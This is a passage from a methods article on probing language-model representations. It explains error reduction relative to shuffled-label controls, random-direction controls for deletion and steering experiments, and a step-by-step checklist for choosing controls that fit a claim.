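For a numerical property, the difference between the errors on the real task and the control depends on the unit. If the errors are 200 and 800 kilometres, the difference is 600 kilometres, or about 373 miles. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* uses error reduction, which is one minus the ratio of the real-task error to the control error, so it is 75% in either unit.

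The choice of control determines what the ratio means. If a researcher shuffles the values among examples that never repeat, the best prediction is the average, and its mean squared error is the variance of the values. If the probe trained on the shuffled values learns to predict this average, the error reduction equals $R^2$.

A probe that overfits will do worse than the average on shuffled values. For ordinary linear regression with $n$ training examples and $d$ normally distributed features, the expected squared error on new data is about

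$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the best linear rule would leave unexplained. With 3,000 examples and 1,000 features, the factor in brackets is 1.5. Suppose that the values have a variance of 1 and the best linear rule would explain half of it. The real probe's error is then 0.75 and the control's is 1.5. The held-out $R^2$ is 0.25, but the error reduction is 0.50, which is the share that the best linear rule would explain. Here the shuffled control is more than a marker of chance, because it corrects for overfitting. The correction is exact only under these assumptions, and a strong penalty on the probe's weights would largely remove the need for it.

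### Controls for changing the representation

Claims about what a network uses need controls on the intervention. *Refit the Probe* shows that deleting the single direction a probe relies on does not remove the property, since a new probe trained after the deletion was as accurate as the original. The paper therefore followed Elazar and colleagues in deleting many directions and comparing the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions.

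In two pretrained models fine-tuned to track whether a count is odd or even, deleting up to 256 directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting random directions removed 2.4% and 1.3%. On a task about nested brackets, deleting random directions removed 42% in one model, so the drop in accuracy would have been hard to interpret without the control.

Shuffled labels can also provide a control for experiments that alter a model's vectors. Yu and colleagues shifted vectors along the directions their probes had found and recorded whether the model assigned more or less blame or responsibility. They compared the effect with that of shifting vectors along a random direction and along a direction from a probe trained the same way on shuffled labels, which had not learned the property. At 60% of the models' depth, the effects passed the tests against both controls and the unaltered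 model in 33 of 50 combinations of model, judgment and property.

### Matching the control to the claim

The right control depends on which other explanation the researcher wants to rule out. A practical order of work is:

1. **Name the rival explanation.** For emotions it might be vocabulary, and for reasoning steps it might be position or the difficulty of the question.
2. **Divide the data by whatever repeats.** All vectors from one chain, and all versions of one story, belong on the same side of the split between training and test data.
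3. **Run shuffled labels through the whole procedure.** Report the result as a check for leaks and lucky results, not as selectivity.
4. **To show that a representation adds to a simpler feature, build a control that keeps the feature.** Either train a baseline on the feature alone, with as much care as the probe, or shuffle the real labels among examples that share its value. If the feature may be hard to read from the representation, use conditional probing.
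5. **To measure memorization, attach fixed random labels to something that occurs in both training and test data.** Check with a lookup table that a perfect memorizer would score well above chance.
6. **To credit the network's training, repeat the probe on an untrained network.** State which weights are random.
7. **To show that the network uses the property, change the representation and observe the output.** Compare the effect with an equally large random change. If the change is a deletion, train a new probe afterwards to check that the property has gone.
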